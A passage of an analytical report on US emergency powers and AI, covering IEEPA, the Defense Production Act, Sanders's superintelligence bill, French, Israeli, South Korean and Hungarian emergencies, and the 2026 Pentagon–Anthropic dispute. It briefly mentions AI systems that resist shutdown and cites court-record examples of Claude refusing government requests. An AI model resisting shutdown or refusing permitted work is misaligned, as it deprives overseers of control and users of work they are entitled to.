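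The Supreme Court limited the 1977 statute on 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used them to impose tariffs. According to ASIL, a society of international lawyers, these included tariffs of up to 145 per cent on some Chinese goods and a baseline of 10 per cent on all trading partners. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) reports that the Court ruled by six votes to three that the statute does not authorise tariffs. *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, summarises the reasoning: the statute lets the president "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a power to regulate does not necessarily include a power to tax.

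TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* notes that only three of the six justices in the majority (Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett) joined the part of the opinion requiring clear authority from Congress for such a large economic power. A president who used IEEPA to take over the training of frontier models would face the same objection, but no majority of the Court is committed to it.

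The ruling ended most of these tariffs within about a year, which Congress had failed to do. But the Court ruled only on what the president may do in an emergency, not on whether one existed. On 24 March Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits, according to the Brennan Center, and he can still use it for anything else the statute allows.

An older law, the Communications Act of 1934, would let a president go further against the networks that AI services depend on. It kept the wartime radio power that Wilson had used in 1917. A president may close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a national emergency, and may do the same to wire communications after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote the law long before data centres existed, and no court has decided how far these powers extend to the internet.

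### The Defense Production Act and other powers that need no declaration

The president can use some strong powers without declaring an emergency, including those under the export-control law behind recent restrictions on AI chips and models, and those under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War measure. The first title of the 1950 Act lets the government require a company to accept a federal contract and fill it before other orders. The president need only consider this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without causing appreciable hardship.

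A defence agency could use a priority order under the Defense Production Act to make a cloud company run the agency's computing jobs before those of other customers. It is less clear that an agency could force a developer to build a model it does not sell, because the regulations let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers report on their largest models, and the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use it against the AI developer Anthropic in 2026.

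The Act also lets the government finance companies through loans, purchases and subsidies. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for this since 2020, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone. The president must normally notify Congress before making loans that total more than $50 million, but he can waive this requirement during a national emergency.

Unlike the National Emergencies Act, the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. At first, this helped limit the Act's powers. At the first major renewal in 1953, Congress let four of the original seven titles expire, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Renewal has since become routine. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, although it lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991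 and again in the autumn of 2025. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could continue existing priority contracts but not place new ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

After that lapse, Congress extended the Defense Production Act to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The current expiry date appears to be 11 December 2026. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included the Act in a list of extensions, most of which ran to that date, alongside clauses on food aid and grain inspection. The Senate put its stopgap funding and extensions into a bill that had originally concerned African trade, as the Congressional Record's *AGOA Extension Act* shows. Trump signed the bill on 2 September,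 according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Few members were probably thinking about priority orders when they voted for it.

Four sections of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One protects companies from damages for obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Another gives companies that cooperate under a government-approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. An AI developer that obeyed an order under the Act would therefore have some protection from the start, whereas AT&T had to wait for Congress to grant it retroactive immunity. If Congress let the rest of the Act lapse, the government could no longer issue new priority orders, but companies would keep these protections.

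### Sanders's speech and his bill

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that "AI is a national emergency". The speech had no legal effect. Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only the president can declare an emergency under the Act, and that the Senate took no vote. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* presented the speech as an appeal to Trump, but in the passages it quotes, Sanders asks Congress to act.

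Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. According to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow a government or have other dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems and oversee the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

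The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Curi (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will control both houses then, but Trump could still veto it.

A formal declaration would do little to bring about the pause Sanders wants. The economic powers statute mainly covers foreign dealings, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to stopping them. A declaration would give Trump more discretion without requiring him to use it for safety. The bill, by contrast, would create permanent powers through ordinary legislation, and its temporary pause has no end date. A president could shorten the pause by hurrying the agency into weak rules, or prolong it by delaying them. Congress made a similar mistake in 1946, when it tied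 the end of its ban on sharing atomic information to international safeguards that never came.

In 2023 *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, an opinion piece in The New Republic, urged President Biden to act alone by declaring an emergency and appointing non-voting directors to the boards of OpenAI and DeepMind. His order would lapse after a year unless the directors identified continuing security concerns and the Secretary of Defense reviewed them. The people running the arrangement would therefore decide whether it ended. Admiral Bullard's experience at RCA also suggests that such directors might achieve little. More worryingly, the piece suggests that in a true emergency the president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against him.

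### Making emergencies lapse unless Congress approves them

The most promising reform would reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to keep it. Senator Mike Lee, a Republican from Utah, proposed this in 2019. Under his bill, an emergency would have ended after 30 days unless both houses approved it, and Congress would also have had to approve each yearly renewal. A Senate committee backed the bill with votes from both parties. In December 2021, the House passed a similar rule as part of a larger package, but the Senate never took up that package.

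*Chadha* would not block this reform, because an approval would go to the president for signature like any other law. A president would need 51 senators and 218 representatives to keep an emergency, whereas opponents now need 67 and 290 to end one. The border emergency of 2019 would have lapsed in mid-March, since the House opposed it by 63 votes. The Covid emergency would almost certainly have survived its first vote in 2020. The thirty-day period would also let the president act before Congress debates the emergency, which addresses much of Vermeule's concern about governments with too little power. The reform would still need a rule for a crisis in which Congress could not meet.

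Lee's bill would have affected few existing emergencies, because it exempted those that rest on the economic powers statute, and nearly all of the 47 do. The exemption would also cover many of the powers that a president is most likely to use on AI companies. Its supporters could argue that Congress has no time to vote on dozens of sanctions programmes every year, but a narrower exemption could cover sanctions on foreign governments and named individuals while still requiring a vote on controls over American firms.

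Congress might also approve AI emergencies out of habit, as it has usually done with the Defense Production Act. Requiring a separate vote on each emergency would help, because leaders could not hide a renewal among unrelated provisions, such as clauses on grain inspection. Thirty days could be too long for some measures. If a president ordered a developer to hand over a copy of its best model, the receiving agency would probably still have a copy after the emergency lapsed.

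Reforming only the National Emergencies Act would leave the Defense Production Act untouched, and might encourage presidents to rely on it more. H.R. 7688, which the House Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would limit control of the civilian market to one year, which the president could extend by up to 180 days by reporting to Congress. On its own, H.R. 7688 would be fairly weak, because the president can declare a national emergency whenever he likes. If those declarations also lapsed after 30 days unless Congress approved them, a president using one to issue priority orders to an AI company would need majorities in both houses to continue.

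## France, Israel and South Korea: three ways emergency measures ended or lasted

In France, a state of emergency ends after twelve days unless parliament votes to extend it, which is the rule Senator Lee proposed for the United States. Between 2015 and 2017, the French parliament extended a state of emergency six times, then moved milder versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Requiring a legislative vote therefore does not guarantee that emergency powers will end. Israel's Supreme Court and South Korea's National Assembly did more to restrain their governments.

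### France: six extensions

On 13 November 2015, Islamic State attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law written for the Algerian war. Officials could now confine people to their homes, search houses by day or night, ban demonstrations and dissolve associations, all without asking a judge first, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Gauvain, 2017), a parliamentary report on the bill that later replaced the emergency. The National Assembly approved the emergency's first extension by 551 votes to 6.

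Police carried out more than 3,000 searches in the first three months. The law required a threat to public order but no link to terrorism, so officials also confined about two dozen climate activists during that December's UN climate conference in Paris. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld several of those orders.

The emergency nearly ended in July 2016. The third extension covered the European football championship and the Tour de France, and left out the power to search. On 14 July Hollande announced that he would let the emergency expire on the 26th. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and within a week parliament had extended the emergency for six months and restored the power to search. A fifth extension kept the emergency in force past the 2017 elections, partly because the government's resignation after the elections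 would otherwise have ended it. Hollande's successor, Emmanuel Macron, let it end on 1 November 2017.

By then officials were using the powers much less. The Assemblée nationale's *Bilan statistique de l’état d’urgence* (2017) counts 62 people under house arrest on 30 June 2017, down from about 400 in the first months. Gauvain attributes the decline to more selective use and a shift towards ordinary criminal investigations. The decline was a good argument for ending the emergency sooner, but after the Nice attack politicians had reason to fear being blamed if they ended it shortly before another one. Extending it by six months carried less political risk because few voters would notice the effect on 62 people.

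Parliament supervised the emergency closely. The assembly's law committee questioned officials under oath and published regular statistics, according to an article in Revue Politique et Parlementaire by one of the two deputies who led the supervision. Judges also annulled many of the house arrests and search orders. These checks corrected individual abuses but did little to end the emergency.

### Four powers move into ordinary law

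The Conseil d'État had warned several times that the renewals could not continue indefinitely and that lasting threats called for permanent laws. This was sound legal advice, but it also gave the government a respectable way to end the emergency while keeping some of its powers. Macron signed the new law on security and terrorism two days before the emergency expired.

| Power | During the emergency | Under the 2017 law |
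|---|---|---|
| Confining a person | At home for up to 12 hours a day, reporting to the police up to three times a day | Within an area at least as large as a municipality, reporting at most once a day, for no more than 12 months |
| Searching a home | On an official's order | Only with a judge's authorisation |
| Closing a place of worship | On an official's order | For up to six months, with 48 hours' notice to allow a court challenge |
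| Controlling access to an area | Wherever officials set up a security zone | Around places and events at risk of terrorism |

Officials may use the new versions only to prevent terrorism, so they can no longer confine climate activists for planning a protest. The judge's role in searches is also a considerable improvement. The result fits Higgs's ratchet fairly well, because the powers shrank after the crisis but remained broader than in early 2015. Hennette Vauchez, a professor of public law, counts the transfer of these powers into ordinary law among the emergency's lasting effects.

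Parliament originally set the four measures to expire on 31 December 2020, according to *PJL relatif à la prévention d’actes de terrorisme et au renseignement* (2021), a briefing by the French bar council (Conseil national des barreaux). It then postponed the expiry to 31 July 2021. *LOI no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021) repealed the expiry clause one day before the measures would have lapsed. In the notes to the bill, published by the Assemblée nationale, the government said that daily use had revealed gaps in the powers, which the bill would also fill.

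A majority in parliament could repeal the four powers at any time, and the courts still hear challenges to their use, so the powers are not locked in. But since 2021 they have stayed in force without the renewal votes they previously needed, so opponents now need a vote to remove them.

### The communications algorithm and AI video surveillance

France introduced two kinds of automated surveillance as experiments, and neither depended on the state of emergency. The first came from an intelligence law of July 2015, six months after the attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo. The law lets the intelligence services use software to search telephone and internet companies' connection records for patterns that might reveal a terrorist. These records show who contacted whom or what, and when. The trial was due to end in 2018.

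Officials started the first such algorithm only in October 2017, so there was a reasonable case for extending the trial. Parliament extended it to 2020 in the law that replaced the emergency, and then by another year, according to a report from the Assemblée nationale. Parliament made the technique permanent in the same July 2021 law that removed the other expiry dates. A summary from the Sénat, the upper house, presents the change as part of a wider update for new technologies such as 5G. Parliament allowed trials of the technique against foreign interference in 2024 and organised crime in 2025. The public has never seen a full account of what the algorithms have found.

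The second experiment was for the Paris Olympics. A law of May 2023 let the police and transport operators use AI software to monitor camera footage of large sporting and cultural events. The software looked for things such as abandoned bags or sudden crowd movements, and the law barred it from using facial recognition. The trial ran until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du lundi 02 février 2026* (2026) records a deputy reading out some of the findings from an official committee's evaluation of the software. Performance varied from one use to another, and the results for crowd movements were still uncertain. These findings are a weak basis for using the software more widely, but they don't show that it is useless, since a system that finds abandoned bags badly in 2024 may find them well later.

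The government's first attempt to prolong the trial failed. Legislators had added the extension to a bill on transport security, and in April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws, struck it out because it was unrelated to the original bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group, cited the ruling when it challenged another law that June. The trial had already lapsed by then, but because the Council's objection was procedural, the government needed only a more suitable bill. It used the one for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the extension, but it was defeated in committee, and Parliament revived the trial until the end of 2027.

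Before that date, in July 2026, the National Assembly passed a broad public-order law known as RIPOST by 351 votes to 179, according to Imaz Press' *Le Parlement adopte définitivement le projet de loi Ripost*. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that the law extends the trial to 2030 and no longer ties it to events. Officials may now use the software for three months at a time around public buildings permanently exposed to terrorism or serious violence, and may renew each authorisation for as long as the threat lasts. Başhoruz's *France : le Conseil constitutionnel valide l’essentiel du projet de loi RIPOST* (2026) reports that the transport minister mentioned the Gare du Nord in Paris, Marseille's main station and airports.

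A group of mostly Green deputies, including Amirshahi and Arrighi, had proposed keeping the 2027 date because no evaluation had convincingly shown that the technology worked. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law in August, and none of the rejected provisions listed in La Gazette France's *Sécurité du quotidien* concerns AI video. Parliament did drop a proposal to test the software in shops.

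La Quadrature du Net, which campaigns against the technology, sees a deliberate strategy of small steps in this history. The record is also consistent with ministers who liked a tool and took each chance to keep it. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister behind RIPOST, was head of the domestic intelligence service when he gave evidence to Gauvain in 2017, and led the Paris police during the Olympics. He probably believes in the software. The companies that supply it, such as Wintics and Videtics, which won contracts in 2023, also have an interest in keeping it in use. The trial began with one Olympics and was continued because of another, but it no longer depends on either.

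### Israel: phone tracking during Covid-19

In March 2020 the Israeli government asked the Shin Bet, the internal security service, to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The service already held the location and call records of practically every mobile phone in the country, which it had collected for counterterrorism since 2002. The health ministry sent the Shin Bet the names of infected people, the Shin Bet worked out which phones had been close to theirs, and the ministry texted the owners an order to quarantine.

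A subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, wanted more time to examine the plan. On the night of 16 March, the cabinet bypassed the subcommittee by issuing emergency regulations. It could do this because the Knesset routinely renews the state of emergency that has been in force since 1948. Two days later the Supreme Court ruled that the tracking would have to stop unless the Knesset set up a committee within days to supervise it, and the Knesset did so.

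On 26 April, six weeks after the tracking began, the court went further and ruled that the government needed a specific law to keep using a secret service against citizens who posed no security threat. The judges accepted that the first weeks had been a real emergency, but gave ministers until the end of the month to start legislating.

The Shin Bet's director, Nadav Argaman, then opposed the legislation, and the government suspended the tracking in June. The new power brought the Shin Bet little benefit, so the agency had less reason to defend it than Higgs would expect. Tracing the sick was not its job, and a public law would draw attention to a database it preferred not to publicize. Infections rose again within weeks, and in July the Knesset passed a temporary law that brought the tracking back.

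In October 2020 the State Comptroller, who audits the government, reported that only about 3.5 per cent of the people the Shin Bet had sent into quarantine turned out to be infected, compared with about 24 per cent of those found by human contact tracers. The comparison is a little unfair, because tracers start with relatives and housemates, who are much more likely to catch the virus than strangers on the same bus. But the Shin Bet's method also made avoidable mistakes. A phone's location could not show whether two people had shared a room or been on different floors of the same building, and many people who appealed against a quarantine order succeeded.

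On 1 March 2021 Israel's Supreme Court limited the tracking to patients who did not cooperate with human tracers. By then the army was tracing contacts on a large scale and about half the population had received a vaccine. This made the decision easier than it would have been a year earlier. Without an alternative, the court might have been more cautious about limiting the tracking. In November 2021 a new government revived the tracking by emergency regulation for the Omicron variant, then dropped it within a week.

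The courts and the Knesset ended the new use after almost a year in which it stopped and restarted. The Shin Bet kept the database, and any later government could again turn it to a new purpose overnight.

### South Korea: martial law for six hours

At about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. The country was not at war or under attack. Yoon accused his opponents of working against the state. They controlled the National Assembly, had cut his budget and were impeaching his officials. The army's first decree banned all political activity, including the assembly's, and put the press under military control.

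South Korea's constitution gives its legislature the power that the US Congress lost after *Chadha*. If a majority of all members demands an end to martial law, the president must lift it and cannot veto the demand. Yoon therefore had to keep at least 150 of the 300 members out of the chamber. Police closed the gates and special forces flew in by helicopter. Legislators climbed the fences while their staff piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 a.m., the 190 who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. At about 4.30 a.m., Yoon announced that he would comply.

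Those 190 votes were 63 per cent of the membership, which comfortably satisfied the rule. If all the absent members had voted to support Yoon, the motion would have fallen short of the two-thirds that the US Congress needs to override a veto.

The constitution was not enough by itself, since soldiers could have reached the chamber first. An officer responsible for the restricted airspace over Seoul held up the troops' helicopters for about forty minutes because nobody would tell him their purpose. Without that delay, the troops would probably have arrived before a majority of legislators. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's superior told him to bring legislators out of the building, but Cho ordered his reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Some of the counterintelligence officers sent to seize the election commission's computers spent the time in convenience stores. Hong Jang-won, a deputy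 director of the intelligence service, testified that he had received a list of politicians to arrest and had not acted on it.

Few of the soldiers and police openly refused their orders. Most asked for clarification, moved slowly or did only part of what they were told, which was safer for them if the coup succeeded. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. It said parliament had been able to vote quickly to lift martial law because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Some researchers fear that AI systems could replace such soldiers and police.

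The criminal courts took longer. In January 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to five years in prison for, among other things, obstructing his own arrest. In February another panel convicted him of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life, though prosecutors had asked for the death penalty. His former defence minister received 30 years. Both men appealed. Their sentences give officials a strong reason to question orders in the next crisis. In 2008, by contrast, the US Congress protected AT&T and other telephone companies from customers' lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance, which gave companies less reason to question such requests.

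### What a study of 60 democracies found

Three countries are too few to show how often emergencies damage a democracy. In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They combined records of declared emergencies with ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that asks thousands of experts to score countries' institutions. They found 54 cases of serious democratic decline in the ratings and accounted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, as they explain in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019).

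The main estimate in an earlier version of *Autocratization by Decree* was that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The revised version raises this to 75 per cent. If two in every hundred democracies began to decline in an ordinary year (an invented figure), a 75 per cent increase would make that three and a half under an emergency, so most emergencies would still pass without a decline. Both versions cover the same countries and years, which suggests that the exact figure depends on choices in the analysis.

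It is much harder to say that the emergencies caused the decline, because a war or an economic collapse can both lead a government to declare an emergency and weaken democracy. The political scientists Djuve and Knutsen wrote during the pandemic that people feared leaders would use the crisis to concentrate power. A leader who already intends to do that may declare an emergency as the first step, as Yoon did. The emergency then contributes to the damage, but a better leader could declare one at much lower risk. The ratings may also partly measure the emergency itself, since a ban on demonstrations lowers a country's score almost by definition.

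Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse, and their evidence supports the comparison. In Turkey, their main example, President Erdoğan used emergency decrees after a failed coup in 2016 to dismiss more than 140,000 people and jail more than 40,000. The government would probably have cracked down anyway, but it could hardly have done so on that scale without the power to rule by decree.

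The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey reports a clear link between emergencies and democratic decline. Five countries with notorious emergencies are even weaker evidence of a general rule, but they help show how emergencies can weaken democracy.

### Hungary's successive emergencies

On 30 March 2020 the Hungarian parliament let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date. The same law set prison terms of up to five years for spreading false or distorted claims about Covid-19. V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* overstates this by saying people could be imprisoned for reporting about Covid-19, but journalists had good reason to worry about who would decide what was false.

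Parliament ended this first emergency in June 2020, and the government declared another that November. In May 2022, a week before the last pandemic emergency was due to end, Orbán's two-thirds majority amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could also justify an emergency. Orbán declared one over the war in Ukraine the same day. Parliament kept extending it, most recently until mid-May 2026. The decrees covered much that had little to do with the virus or the war, including taxes on banks and shops.

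Orbán lost Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026, after six years in which the country had been under an emergency for all but a few months. Parliament had to vote again for the emergency to continue beyond May, so his successors could end it by doing nothing. Voters could still remove the people who held the powers, even though repeated renewals by a loyal majority had looked about as close to lock-in as an elected government is likely to get.

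### How quickly each check worked

| Country | What restrained the government | Time since the measure began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Vote of the legislature | 2½ hours | Yoon lifted martial law 3½ hours later |
| South Korea | Constitutional Court | 4 months | Yoon lost office |
| Israel | Supreme Court | 6 weeks | The government had to seek a specific law |
| Israel | Supreme Court | Almost 1 year | Tracking only of uncooperative patients |
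| France | The president's decision not to seek another extension | Almost 2 years | The emergency ended, but four powers survived in milder form |
| France | Constitutional Council, on AI video | Almost 2 years | The trial lapsed, and parliament later revived it |
| Hungary | National election | 6 years | Orbán lost office |

South Korea's check was fast partly because the abuse was obvious. Yoon attacked the legislature itself, on live television, without a real crisis that might have persuaded its members to wait. French legislators were responding to real attacks, and most of them wanted the powers they were voting for. Lee's reform would help against a president who acts alone, as Trump did over the border wall in 2019. It would help much less in the months after a deadly AI incident, when most members of Congress might agree with the president.

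Israel's Supreme Court could act within days because the government had announced the tracking, whereas the NSA's warrantless programme stayed secret for four years. By 2021 Israel could also replace the tracking easily, as the NSA could when it gave up collecting telephone records in bulk.

An AI emergency could easily resemble the French and Israeli cases more than the Korean one. The government would be extending existing software and databases, most voters would see no soldiers, and the danger might be real. If an agency secretly ordered a developer to give it unrestricted access to a model, the company's own lawyers and engineers might be the only people able to ask questions or work slowly.

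## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from using Claude in department work. Within hours of the break, Anthropic's rival OpenAI agreed to supply the department. A federal court in California has since ruled that the government punished Anthropic illegally, but an appeals court in Washington has upheld the exclusion under a different law.

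### The contract and the two refusals

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin draws on both sides' emails and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

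Anthropic let the department use Claude in ways that ordinary customers could not, including for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But its terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human involved. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do or switch the model off once the department had installed it.

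In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the Pentagon's own platforms. The Pentagon insisted that Anthropic drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

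Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. As models improved, the first objection would weaken and the second would grow stronger. For example, an agency might lawfully hold the location records, purchases and public posts of millions of people, far more than its analysts could ever read. A model might compile a profile of every person from those records without anyone breaking the law, so a promise to use Claude lawfully would not prevent it.

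### Ultimatum and designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, and whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

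The two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy and the other that the Pentagon needed it. They were still effective together, because they left Anthropic no safe way to refuse.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, which would have covered even work unrelated to military contracts.

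Officials completed the paperwork afterwards. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. He relied on a four-page memorandum finished the day before by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about a new draft of the contract, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received its designation letter the same day. On 5 March the department's chief information officer told staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. By then the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun to cut off access.

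Losing the contract was the smallest of these threats. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, at least ten times the contract's total value. Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses generously because it was suing over them, but more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company, many of them worried about being associated with it.

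### What the designation does in law

Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the older one in 2010, when it feared that suppliers in a global market could slip malicious code into military systems. The department's own instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The label normally applies to companies linked to foreign adversaries, as Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, points out. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls its use against Anthropic unprecedented. (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

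| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
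| Result so far | Designation unlawful (August 2026) | Exclusion lawful (September 2026), with a request for rehearing pending |

Under the 2010 law, the secretary can exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those that command forces or process intelligence. He must first determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would be enough, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The law does not let him bar the supplier from supplying other agencies, or forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The government later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on all commercial dealings.

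### The California rulings

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. Lin blocked the measures challenged in her court on 26 March, but her injunction still allowed the department to stop using Claude by ordinary lawful means. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. On 27 August Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

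Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech. Michael's memorandum said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers replied that the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe them, because the two limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the department calling them a supply chain risk, and Hegseth first raised the idea after the dispute reached the newspapers. She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

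Lin held that, under the 2010 law, a company openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic testified that this was impossible, because an installed model does not change and the department tests each new one before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued instead that a future model might contain hidden flaws, a risk that applies to any developer's models.

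Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei assured the department before the designation that the company had no objection. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. This complaint is more serious, because no commander could sensibly plan an operation around a phone call to a supplier. But the call was a way to relax the limits, and the department could have rejected the arrangement and bought another model.

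Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers. She did not decide whether the government had also discriminated against Anthropic's viewpoint. She accepted that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

In the Washington case, three judges refused on 8 April to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while they considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets vital technology "during an active military conflict". The United States had attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Anthropic's deadline. The war gave the judges a reason to defer to the executive similar to the one an AI emergency could provide, although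 nobody had declared such an emergency.

The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The company's motives made no difference. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the department, cites examples from the court record of Claude refusing government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents.

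The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department acted because Anthropic had refused its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Henderson's reading seems better. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's definition could cover all of them. The secretary must still find that the risk is significant and that no less intrusive measure would address it, but if a court defers to him on both findings, little else restrains him. The majority did face a real problem, though, because a model that unexpectedly refuses an order can endanger troops whatever its developer intended, and the 2018 law does say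 "any person".

The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Their retaliation rulings are much harder to reconcile, because the courts reached opposite conclusions about why the government had acted. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies.

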